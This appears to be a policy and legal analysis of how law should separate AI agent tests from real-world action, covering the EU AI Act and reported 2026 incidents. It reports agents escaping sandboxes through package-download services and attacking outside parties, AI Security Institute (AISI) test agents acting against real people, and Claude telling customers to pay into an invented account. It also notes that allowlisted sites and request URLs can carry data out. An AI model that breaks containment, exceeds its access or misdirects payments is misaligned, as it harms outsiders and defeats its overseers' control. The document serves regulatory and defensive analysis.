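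Waymo already had permission to carry the public when this happened. A car can complete a minimum mileage without meeting every unusual situation, just as an AI agent can pass a fixed set of tests and still fail at something they left out. Staged permits are useful partly because the regulator can withdraw one kind of access without shutting down the whole programme.

### Nuclear weapons

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not prohibit computer simulations of explosions, and it does not define "explosion". The United States reads the treaty as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction but allowing "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material without producing one.

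Since only an explosion breaks the treaty, nobody inspects the simulations. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for shock waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces from explosions. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections and lets members suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations, but only once it is in force. It has never entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. North Korea, which has not signed, tested six bombs between 2006 and 2017. The network detected all six, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions under its own powers.

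Governments have disagreed since the negotiations about whether leaving simulation unrestricted weakened the treaty. One aim stated in its preamble is to constrain the development and improvement of nuclear weapons. India refused to sign in 1996, partly because it thought countries with advanced laboratories would keep improving their weapons without explosions. Later events give this objection some support. The United States built supercomputers and a large laser facility to study its weapons without exploding them, and it plans to certify a new submarine warhead, the W93, without an explosive test.

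The treaty's defenders reply that simulations depend on data from real explosions. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 before it stopped in 1992, and France held a last series in 1995 and 1996, partly to collect data for its simulation programme. A country without this data can run the same kind of software but has much less reason to trust the results, especially for an unfamiliar design. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, some American opponents had the opposite worry from India's, arguing that simulation was too unproven to keep the existing weapons reliable.

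The ban seems to hold back newcomers, as its defenders argue, but to hold back the established nuclear powers less, as India argues. Banning only explosions also had a practical reason. Sensors can detect an explosion from another continent but not a calculation on a government computer, and few governments would let foreign inspectors into their weapons laboratories.

### The forms a rule can take

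These precedents provide several possible models for a rule on AI agents. The trading rules have their own row because they neither exempt tests nor require a permit for them.

| Form | Precedent | What triggers the duties | Who checks the containment | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Simulated driving in California | Nothing, until the car enters a public road | The company, if anyone | The ordinary road rules apply |
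| Graded containment | Modified microbes in EU laboratories | Any contained use, with heavier duties at higher risk | The laboratory, then the authority | Immediate report; the authority can suspend the work |
| Compulsory separation | Trading algorithms | Deployment or a substantial update | The firm | The firm cancels its orders; the regulator can penalise it |
| Staged permits | Driverless cars on California's roads; field trials of modified organisms | Each step towards wider exposure | The authority, before each step | The company loses some or all of its permission |
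| Ban on the final act only | Nuclear explosions | An explosion | Nobody checks simulations; sensors look for explosions | Diplomatic measures and possibly sanctions |

A legislator can combine these forms. California exempts simulation but requires permits for road tests, and the EU sets graded containment rules for laboratory work but requires consent for each release. The EU's AI Act also treats testing in real-world conditions differently from other research. For AI agents, graded containment looks best for closed tests, and staged permits look best for tests with live access. A full exemption works for simulated driving largely because a virtual car cannot accidentally end up on a real road, but an agent can escape a closed test through a leak in its containment.

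### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The most important difference is that an agent may search for a way out. A microbe can leave a laboratory through the air, in waste water or on someone's clothes, but it does not look for gaps in a filter. Engineers can therefore design a filter around the microbe's physical properties and expect it to work equally well next year. An agent tries one approach after another to complete its task. If leaving the sandbox would help, it may find and use a route out, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

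A fixed list of containment measures, like the one for laboratories, would therefore go out of date as models improve. A regulator could still set levels, but each level would have to require that an agent at least as capable as the one being tested has recently tried and failed to break out. That failure would not prove that the next agent will also fail.

Regulators would also find it harder to sort AI tests into risk classes than biological ones. A biologist who modifies a bacterium usually starts with a known organism and can consult international lists of dangerous ones. An AI developer often finds out what a new model's risk class should be by evaluating it. Putting every doubtful case in the stricter class would be reasonable for the most advanced developers, but it would burden a university group testing a small, well-understood model unless the regulator published a list of models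 that qualify for lighter treatment.

The nuclear comparison is weakest for rules about capability. Someone who has simulated a bomb still needs the material and a factory to make a real one, whereas an agent trained in a simulation is already the finished product. A rule that banned only the final act would therefore allow much more with agents than the test-ban treaty allows with weapons.

Breaches are also harder to notice with AI agents. People can see a car on a freeway, and an underground explosion shakes the ground, but some victims of Anthropic's July incidents had not noticed the intrusions. A duty to report accidents immediately achieves little if neither the tester nor the victim knows that one has happened.

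Human supervision is also weaker for agents than for cars. California relies on a driver who can take the wheel, and watching one car is about as much as one person can do. An agent can send requests faster than anyone can read them, and a developer may run thousands of tests at once. Knight's staff failed to act on 97 emails about a single router. A person supervising agents would need software that could stop the agents automatically.

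Finally, laboratories can wait 90 days for consent more easily than AI developers can. No authority could approve each of the many thousands of tests a large developer runs. The EU's rules for laboratories suggest a partial solution. A laboratory notifies the authority about its premises once and can then carry out further class 1 work without notifying it again. A regulator could likewise approve a test facility for models up to a certain level of capability. But engineers can change a test environment in minutes, and one changed setting can connect it to the internet, so the approval would have to depend on checks that the facility repeats after every change.

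## Defining where a test becomes real-world action

A simulation exemption needs wording that separates a test from real-world action. Exempting "agents in a sandbox" is not enough, because it would treat all sandboxes alike even though they differ in whether agents can reach the internet. Novita AI sells sandboxes with internet access on unless the customer turns it off, while access in those sold by Daytona depends on the customer's tier. METR's evaluation software normally blocks internet access by default, but its manual warns that this protection is not automatic on every kind of infrastructure.

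Names for types of test setting have a similar problem, because they can describe how realistic a test is without showing whether it could harm anyone. *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (Genicot and Moraes, 2025) describes a Swedish scheme with three levels: laboratories, simulated environments and real-world testbeds. The testbeds operate in "real-world, or close to real-world, conditions". A very realistic test may still harm nobody, and a crude one may harm a stranger if it has an open connection to outside systems.

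Drafters could instead base the exemption on what the developer intended, what the agent is connected to, what effects it has, or whether an independent party has shown that the environment contains the agent. In the sample clauses below, the "operator" is whoever runs the agent.

### The developer's intention

*This Act does not apply to an agent that its operator runs only as a test, without intending it to affect anyone outside the test.*

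This clause is easy to apply before a test starts, because operators know their own plans and can write them down. It also spares an honest tester whose equipment fails.

A UK AISI exercise shows the problem with the clause. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise took place on a simulated network, but staff had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools. They ran it 122 times, using seven models, and in ten runs an agent took action against real people or organisations, including an open-source maintainer. The clause would have exempted all 122 runs because nobody at the institute intended any of these actions.

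A stricter version would depend on what the operator should have foreseen. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, takes account of a product's "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as its intended purpose. But people can disagree about what was foreseeable. UK AISI said it had not anticipated the extent and severity of the agents' behaviour. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had internet access and no classifiers. A court could settle such a disagreement afterwards, but the operator needs to know beforehand which rules apply.

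The Cyber Resilience Act also lets companies release unfinished software for testing if they do so for a limited time and display a sign that the software does not comply with the law. The sign helps people decide whether to install the software, but it would not have helped the maintainer in UK AISI's case, who never chose to take part in a test.

Intention fits better in the rules on penalties, where a court can treat a careless operator more leniently than a deliberate one.

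### The agent's connections

*This Act applies to an agent while any direct or indirect connection links it to a network, account, machine or person outside the test environment, whether or not the operator knows of the connection.*

Engineers can check a test's connections before it begins, and the result does not depend on what anyone believes. This clause would have covered the tests behind Anthropic's July incidents from the start.

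The Cyber Resilience Act has wording that rules for AI agents could copy. It applies to products on the market if their intended or foreseeable use involves a "direct or indirect logical or physical data connection" to a device or network. A logical connection runs through a software interface, and a physical one runs through a medium such as wires or radio waves. A connection is indirect when the product is part of a larger system that can connect directly.

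Indirect connections matter for agents because many tests may share a computer. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study that puts agents in invented worlds, reports that agents in early runs without a sandbox came across parallel runs by accident and began interacting with them. If one run in such a set-up had internet access, the others might be able to use it too.

The main objection to a connection criterion is that it covers too much. American law sets security requirements for medical devices that can connect to the internet. The FDA, which regulates these devices, proposed to include any device able to connect "whether intentionally or unintentionally, through any means". According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, the manufacturer Iradimed objected that this would cover any device with a port or a radio, even one that could not get online without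 an attachment. Iradimed suggested covering only devices that people intentionally connect. The FDA kept its broad reading in the final guidance, and the law firm Hogan Lovells lists a USB port among the features that could bring a device under it.

Iradimed's suggestion would be a mistake in a rule for agents, because it would exclude every leak. But its complaint partly applies here too, since almost every agent test needs a connection to carry commands from the model to its tools. In one experiment, UK AISI cut off all external network access except internal relays to the language model, then asked an agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent worked out the institute's name, the operator's full name and the layout of part of its cloud infrastructure. That is a security concern for the institute, but the agent could do little to outsiders with the information while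 it had no way to reach them. The clause therefore needs an exception for a channel that only carries text between the model and the test's own equipment.

### Effects outside the test

*An agent may not change data, obtain private data, move money or property, operate a machine or contact a person outside the test environment unless its operator has met the conditions in this Act.*

This clause addresses harm directly. It exempts closed tests without having to define "closed", and it applies equally to leaks and escapes. The words about private data are necessary because an agent can copy a customer database without changing it.

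Effects come too late to trigger precautions. UK AISI identified no unsanctioned actions in 112 of its 122 runs, but it could not have known beforehand which ten would go wrong. Under this clause alone, it would have had no duty to monitor any run until an agent's actions had already had effects. The clause works well as a prohibition, but a legislator needs another criterion for deciding when monitoring must begin.

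### Proven containment

*An agent is exempt while it runs in an environment that an independent assessor has tested and found closed, provided that the operator repeats the assessor's checks after every change.*

Here the operator has to produce evidence before getting the exemption. Singh and colleagues grade test environments by a similar standard. They rate containment as strong only if its barriers are documented and tested, and as moderate if the documents are plausible but the testing is incomplete. An assessor also has to look for every way the agent could affect something. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox is effective only if all relevant effects pass through its controls.

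Some of this checking can be automatic. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Before each run, the software tests the sandbox's boundary using the same permissions as the agent, and a failed isolation check invalidates the run. This shows that a check before every run is practical, though it would not satisfy the sample clause, because its purpose is to prevent cheating and the benchmark's designers check their own sandbox.

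The clause is too strict for the doctoral student with an offline computer, whose test is safe but who has no assessor's report. A legislator could let operators certify such simple cases themselves. The clause can also be too lenient, because an assessor may approve an environment that has an unknown flaw. The exemption should therefore end as soon as an agent gets out of the environment, even if the assessor's approval is still valid.

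### A scale of access

An agent's connections differ in how much harm they allow. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a paper on the software around agents, separates three levels of access: reading files, editing them inside a sandbox, and full access, which includes networks, passwords and publishing. Legislators need finer distinctions, because full access here covers both an agent that looks up a web page and one that can empty a bank account.

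| Access | Can the agent harm outsiders? | Duties that could start here |
|---|---|---|
| Network: no outside connection | Only by escaping | Check the connections and keep a record |
| Network: stored copies of software packages | Only by escaping or through a leak | Check that the store cannot fetch anything from outside |
| Network: read-only browsing of live sites | Yes | Limit the sites and the number of requests; monitor the test and be able to stop it |
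| Network: accounts that can write | Yes, directly | Get human approval for risky actions; report incidents |
| Money: play money | No | None |
| Money: capped real funds | Yes, but the cap limits what the agent can spend | Have the payment company enforce the cap; compensate anyone who loses money |
| Money: open payment authority | Yes | Get approval for large or unusual payments; carry insurance |
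| Machine: simulator | No | None |
| Machine: fenced robot | Not while the fence holds, though it can hurt staff inside | Fit an emergency stop and a gate that cuts the power |
| Machine: public space | Yes | Obtain a permit, as for driverless cars in California |

On the scale of network access, the risk to outsiders rises most clearly between stored packages and live browsing. A package store is closed only if the operator fills it beforehand. If it fetches missing packages from a public registry when the agent requests them, it gives the agent a path to the outside. OpenAI's agents got out through a service of this kind in July 2026.

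Limiting an agent to a list of approved websites does not cut it off from the outside world either. Docker, whose software many developers use to isolate programs, warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub gives an agent access to anything users have put there, and that the agent could send data out through the site. Docker's filter controls which sites the agent contacts but does not inspect the data they exchange.

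On the money scale, outsiders can first lose something when the funds are real. A cap limits losses from the agent's own spending, but not what other people pay because of the agent. In Anthropic's office shop, Claude for a time told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. A customer who did so could lose money even if the agent had no authority to spend any.

According to Singh and colleagues, machine failures can first reach the physical world when engineers connect real devices to a simulated environment. They call for emergency stops, isolation and interlocks (devices that prevent a machine from moving in unsafe conditions). Workplace safety law already protects staff, and a fence keeps the danger away from the public, so duties to outsiders can wait until the robot leaves the fenced area.

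The riskiest kind of access an agent has should determine which duties apply to its operator. For example, if a robot is safely behind a fence but its controller can also send email, the operator should meet the duties for accounts with write access.

### Why read-only access is hard to guarantee

Whether a web request only reads something depends on the website as well as the agent. Browsers fetch pages with a type of request that the web's technical standard classes as "safe". According to the definition quoted by the software consultancy thoughtbot, the sender of a safe request does not ask for or expect any change on the server. The standard accepts that the server may make a change anyway, and an earlier version, which appears in Connected's *Safe Methods*, states that it is "not possible to ensure" that a server has no side effects when someone fetches a page. For example, opening a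 link in an email may immediately confirm an order or cancel a subscription, so an agent that only follows links could do either.

Reading a web page also sends information out. A web address can contain search terms or other text, so an agent that has seen confidential data could reveal some of it in the addresses it requests. An agent that requests thousands of pages in a few minutes may also make a small website unusable for everyone else.

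Operators can reduce these risks by filtering network requests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ceLLMate, a system for browsing agents that controls these requests instead of the agent's clicks. The reasoning is that any change to a website must eventually reach the site's servers as a request. Such a filter could block requests of types that normally change something, such as submitting a form. It could not reliably recognise an ordinary-looking link that cancels a subscription, because only the website's owner knows what the server will do.

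A stored copy avoids the problem. *FutureSim* (2026) replays archived news to test how well agents forecast real events. The agents have no live web search and can see only articles published up to the simulated date, so they read real content without sending requests to any news site. A legislator could count an archive like this as closed and live browsing as open, even when the operator filters it carefully. This would put heavier duties on tests that need up-to-date pages or pages that nobody thought to store, but live monitoring seems a reasonable requirement for tests that use other people's websites.

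### People who act for the agent

The email tool in Anthropic's office shop could not send real emails. Messages that Claude wrote to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, the company that ran the experiment with Anthropic. Its employees played the wholesaler and restocked the shop. An inspector who examined only the email tool would have found no route to the outside world, even though Claude's requests led people to put real goods on sale. Andon Labs also has a fully simulated version of the business, called Vending-Bench. An agent could write the same order there, but nobody would deliver real goods.

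A rule based on connections should therefore include people: *A person who sends, carries out or passes on an agent's requests outside the test environment is a connection.* Otherwise an operator could avoid the rule by paying someone to copy the agent's messages into an ordinary email account.

The clause covers only people who pass on or carry out what the agent asks for, so a test does not become open just because researchers read the results and may act on them. A researcher who reads a transcript and writes a paper about it does neither. Some cases will be borderline, such as an engineer who installs a program that an agent recommended. If the engineer independently decides to use the program, it is better to apply the rules on using software, as with the faulty hospital program discussed earlier.

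Involving a person can add duties, even though many rules ask for human approval as a safeguard, because a person who sends 200 emails an hour without reading them provides no safeguard. The person's review should count as approval only if they see the whole message, know that an agent wrote it, have time to consider it and are free to refuse. An operator who arranges this still has a connection but has also met the duty to get approval.

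Even careful people may not prevent the worst outcomes. UK AISI credited human judgement with preventing them in its test, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### Six set-ups compared

The table applies the four sample clauses to six set-ups and counts people as connections. "Test" means the agent is exempt or has broken no restriction, and "real" means the Act's restrictions apply. The table assumes that the operator is honest and that no agent has escaped.

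| Set-up | Intention | Connections | Effects | Proven containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed hacking exercise | Test | Test | Test | Test, once an assessor has checked it |
| The same exercise with a software-download service | Test | Real if the service can fetch from outside; otherwise test | Test until the agent affects something outside | Test only if the assessor finds that the service cannot reach outside |
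| An agent that trades on live prices with play money | Test | Real, because of the price feed | Test | Real, unless "closed" allows a one-way feed |
| An agent whose emails a person sends on | Test, if the operator sees it as an experiment and expects no outside effect | Real | Real from the first email | Real |
| A robot controller that learned in simulation and now runs a fenced robot | Test | Test, if the robot and fence are part of the test environment | Test | Test, once an assessor has checked the fence and controls |
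| A simulated shop that places real orders | Test, if the operator believes the orders are simulated | Real | Real from the first order | Real |

An honest operator could describe all six as tests, so intention does little to separate them. In the shop, relying on intention would wrongly classify the case as a test when the operator has made a mistake and a supplier is about to send goods nobody wants.

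The download service shows why connections are a better trigger than effects. If the service can fetch from outside, the operator should start monitoring before the agent uses it, because waiting for an effect would mean waiting for a break-in. If the service contains only stored packages, the exercise is closed and the disagreement does not arise.

The connection clause is too strict for the trading agent, because none of its orders reach a market and it can lose only simulated money. The trading rules described earlier count market data as part of the live environment, but they let firms test in a separate environment. A rule for agents could make an exception for a feed that only delivers data into the test. The exception would require that the agent cannot send requests through the feed and that the environment contains no login for a real trading account. If the agent can choose which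 web pages to fetch prices from, it is browsing live sites and the exception should not apply.

If a connection clause mentioned only networks and machines, the agent with a human go-between would count as a test and be treated like the closed hacking exercise, even though its emails reach strangers.

Whether the robot's movement counts as real-world action depends on how the drafter defines the test environment. If the environment consists only of software, a real robot is outside it and the restrictions apply. If it includes the area behind the fence, the robot can move without affecting anyone outside. The second definition makes more sense for a rule meant to protect the public. Having trained the controller in simulation doesn't change the classification, because the risk now comes from the machine it is moving.

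A legislator can use all four criteria for different purposes. Connections can determine when precautions begin, effects can define what the law forbids, proof of containment can earn lighter duties, and intention can influence the penalty. The central clause might read: *An operator must meet the duties for live access whenever an agent has a connection to anything outside the test environment, including through a person. A channel that only delivers data into the environment, or only carries text between the model and the test's own equipment, does not count. The operator must prove that an exception applies.*

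Under this wording, light duties would apply to the closed hacking exercise, the trading agent with a one-way feed and the fenced robot. The duties for live access would apply to the agent with the human go-between and the shop with real orders. They would also apply to the exercise with the download service, unless the operator could prove that the service could not fetch anything from outside.

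## The European Union's exemption for research and testing

The research exemption in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, depends mainly on timing and ends when the developer releases a model or puts it to use. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the legislature wrote the rules on such tests for planned trials, such as an employer trying recruitment software on willing applicants. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were not planned trials, so lawyers and officials disagree about whether the Act applies to them.

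### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads "sole" narrowly, so that the exemption does not cover any model that also has a commercial purpose. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and wrote before the incidents.

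The Act does not define scientific research, but one of its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run in a full-scale factory. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it, but not work on a better training method for commercial models. Pistillo concedes that scale is an unreliable guide, since particle physics at CERN is scientific research on an enormous scale. Even so, Article 2(6) probably does not cover the models in the 2026 incidents, unless a company could show that it had built one for science alone.

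Article 2(8) is much broader, excluding "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The developer must still obey other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing still apply.

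Article 2(8) does not require a closed environment. It treats a sealed test and a careless one with an open internet connection the same way, provided neither counts as testing in real-world conditions. The EU's rules for genetically modified microbes, by contrast, impose duties on laboratory work from the start.

The exclusion also ends at release, so it does not cover tests of a model already on sale. For each of the 2026 incidents, an investigator would have to compare the test date with the date the model reached the EU market.

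The Act defines its two terms for release broadly. A company places a model or system on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use for its intended purpose, including the company's own use in the EU. The second term applies only to systems, meaning models together with the software around them. An agent is normally a system in this sense.

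### Planned trials

Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The tester must aim to gather reliable data and to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such testing does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60.

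Article 57 covers trials inside a regulatory sandbox. The developer agrees a plan with a national authority, which can suspend the testing if nobody can reduce a serious risk. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine under the Act, but remains liable for damage to third parties. Under Article 58, the authority and the developer must agree specific safeguards before any real-world trial in the sandbox. Article 59 lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data if they keep it in a "functionally separate, isolated and protected" environment. This shows that the legislature could write a requirement for technical isolation, though it wrote this one to protect personal data.

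For trials outside a regulatory sandbox, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* describes a written plan covering the trial's aims, methods, place, participants, duration and monitoring. The developer must get the plan approved by the national authority that polices products. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires explicit approval. A trial may last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the trial and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

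Participants must give informed consent. Article 61 requires the developer to tell them beforehand what the trial involves, how long it will last and how they can ask for a decision to be reversed. Under Article 60, they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and authorities can make unannounced inspections. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must report it and either fix the problem at once, suspend the trial until it has done so, or end the trial.

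### When an agent gets out

These conditions suit an employer, school or hospital that wants to try a system on people who have agreed to take part, but they are a poor fit for accidents.

| | A planned trial of recruitment software | An agent that gets out of a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| What is under test | A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses | A general-purpose model with tools, usually with no listed use |
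| Purpose | The one its maker intended: ranking applicants | Breaking into a fictional target; nobody intended an attack on a real one |
| Reason for real-world conditions | To learn whether the system meets the Act's requirements | None, because the developer did not choose them |
| Plan and approval | Before the trial | None for the real-world part |
| Consent | Applicants agree and can withdraw | The people affected do not know about the test |
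| Reversal | The employer can ignore a ranking | The developer can delete stolen data but cannot undo the intrusion |

An unplanned exit meets only part of the definition of "testing in real-world conditions" in Article 3(57). It happens outside a simulated environment, but it does not match the parts about intended purpose and checking compliance. On the ordinary reading, it is therefore not excluded from the research exemption as real-world testing. This result is perverse, because a developer that carefully plans a small trial has a long list of duties, while one that loses control of an agent may have none.

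A court might stretch the definition to avoid that result, but the Commission would still have trouble using Article 60, whose conditions apply only to high-risk systems. These are mostly systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, or for the safety of products. If the exit did count as a trial, it would violate nearly every condition and lose the protection of Article 3(57). Even then, the Commission would have to prove separately that the company had placed the model on the market.

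A deliberate test with live access comes closer to meeting the definition. If a company ran something like Anthropic's office shop in the EU, the agent would be doing the job its makers intended, with real customers. But selling snacks is not a high-risk use, so Article 60's duties would not apply there either.

### Use inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves long before the public can. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Whether the Act covers this period of internal use matters for the 2026 incidents, because the research exemption ends once a model is on the market or a system is in service.

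Under Recital 97, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model do not apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, provided that the use does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a hacking evaluation is a purely internal process. The Commission could reply that safety testing is essential for selling a model, since the Act requires it for the most powerful ones, and that a break-in affects people's rights if the agent obtains their personal data. The personal data argument is stronger because it depends on what happened in the particular case, while the safety testing argument would turn almost any pre-release evaluation into regulated use.

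The recital also states that a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo considers this the more persuasive argument that the law covers internal use. If staff in the EU use an unreleased coding agent for their daily work, the agent is in service and the model inside it counts as being on the market. Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the law would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest.

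The internal-use argument is hard to apply to a test for two reasons. First, putting into service means first use *in the Union* for the intended purpose, and nobody has settled what that requires of an American company that runs its tests outside it. Second, Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting whatever happens before any deployment, internal or external, so an evaluation run before staff start using a model would still be exempt. The argument therefore works best if the company was already using the model for ordinary work when the test went wrong.

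### Duties for the most powerful models

Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must keep the model secure, report serious incidents, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, lists cyber offences and AI acting outside human control among the risks that developers must address.

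The word "development" is the best evidence in the Act's text that it covers what happens in a test. The voluntary code of practice is more explicit. As Pistillo explains, signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also promise to report how they have used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models.

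Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. On a literal reading, a model that its developer never releases is not legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 never applies to it.

The two provisions can be reconciled if the duty becomes enforceable at release but also covers risks that arose during development. A company that sells a model would then have to show that it had dealt with the risks of building and testing it. This reading gives the word "development" some effect without making the exemption meaningless. But a company could test a dangerous model, lose control of it, decide not to sell it and never have to account for the risk under Article 55. A broader reading, which applies the duty from the start of training, would protect the public better but is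 harder to reconcile with Article 3(63).

A company's duties for an unreleased version may depend largely on whether it counts as a new model. If it is only a further stage of a model already on sale, the company has duties for it now, but if it is a new model, the company can argue that those duties have not begun.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The legislature signed it on 8 July, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 2(6), 2(8), 3(57) and 55, so the dispute concerns the original text.

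The amendments make planned trials easier. Article 60, which used to cover only the Act's list of high-risk uses, now also covers high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets national governments permit trials of AI in a further group of products, including cars and aircraft, under a plan agreed beforehand. Governments have until 2 August 2027 to set up their regulatory sandboxes, a year longer than before.

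The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may now run its own regulatory sandbox. It would be open to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including many agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that wants to test an agent with live access could agree a plan there and have officials supervise the trial. But joining is voluntary, and a developer that believes its test is closed has little reason to apply.

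For the same group of systems, the AI Office gained powers to inspect premises, order a company to keep its data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers could help investigators find out what an agent did, but they do not create a duty to contain it.

A new ban in the Omnibus keeps the Act's usual boundary between developing AI and marketing or using it. Companies may not market, put into service or use AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, but under recital 12 the ban should not stop developers from building the technical capability. Recital 13 protects legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the related ban on child abuse material. The recitals also describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". A company that breaks a promise in a code has not automatically broken the Act, though this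 could be evidence that it assessed its risks badly.

### The dispute over the Act's reach

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). He also told MLex that the Act is "not enough" for the most advanced models, and he is not arguing that the companies should go unregulated. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) support his reading for a model that nobody has released or used. But "clearly" goes too far, because Article 55 mentions development and the exemption does not cover models already on sale.

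Scannell also told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but he is right that the final penalty for refusing is a fine, under Article 101. An unreleased model would not be on the market to be withdrawn.

The Commission's position that internal use might count as placing a model on the market has some support in its own guidelines, which, according to Pistillo, give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of market placement. But if every internal test placed a model on the market, there would be no testing left for Article 2(8) to exclude. The Commission has promised to judge each incident on its facts, but it still needs a way to distinguish use from testing.

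An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different account, which 黃 also reports. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act at the testing stage, but the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as OpenAI's did because Hugging Face has EU customers. Most people would expect the boundary to be there, but this position fits the Act's text least well. The Act applies when a company *supplies* a model or system on the market, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. The Act also covers some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but recital 22 refers to output intended for use there, and the victim of a break-in is not using the agent's output in any normal sense.

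Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. EU courts interpret laws in the light of their purpose and tend to read exceptions narrowly, so a judge could accept that an agent attacking a stranger's server is no longer part of a "testing activity". Even then, the Commission would have to name an article that the company broke, because ending the exemption does not create a duty. Courts are also reluctant to uphold a fine when the law did not make the duty clear beforehand. Data protection law and national liability rules also apply to experiments. Criminal laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to show when an agent gets out by accident.

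Lagodinsky, the member of the European Parliament, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He told MLex that the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to cover agents that break out of their tests. Of the five positions, his is the easiest to defend from the text, because he accepts that it leaves the matter open. New guidelines would be quick, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. An amendment need not take long either, since the Digital Omnibus became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

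Such an amendment would have to end the exemption while an agent under test has live access, as the connection clause discussed earlier would. It would also have to state what the developer must then do, such as monitor the test, stop it and report what happened. Without these duties, the law would apply to the agent but contain no rule for it.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission has been in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer. On 31 July 2026, its officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before making them public, Foo reports. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". On the same day, the EU added a 38-person enforcement team to the AI Office, according to 黃.

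On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. MLex described the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission was also working with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By then another incident had come to light, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website. This gave the Commission a more direct link to the EU than Hugging Face's customers did.

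Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in two speeches in October. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Constantin adds, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. The question about environments suggests that the Commission considers containment part of a developer's duties, though a request for information does not establish such a duty.

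On 25 November, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that each company had received two requests and answered both. The last replies had arrived the day before. 黃 reports that in the second round the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Regnier would not disclose the numbers.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings might open that month. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said that the decision could be delayed until January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

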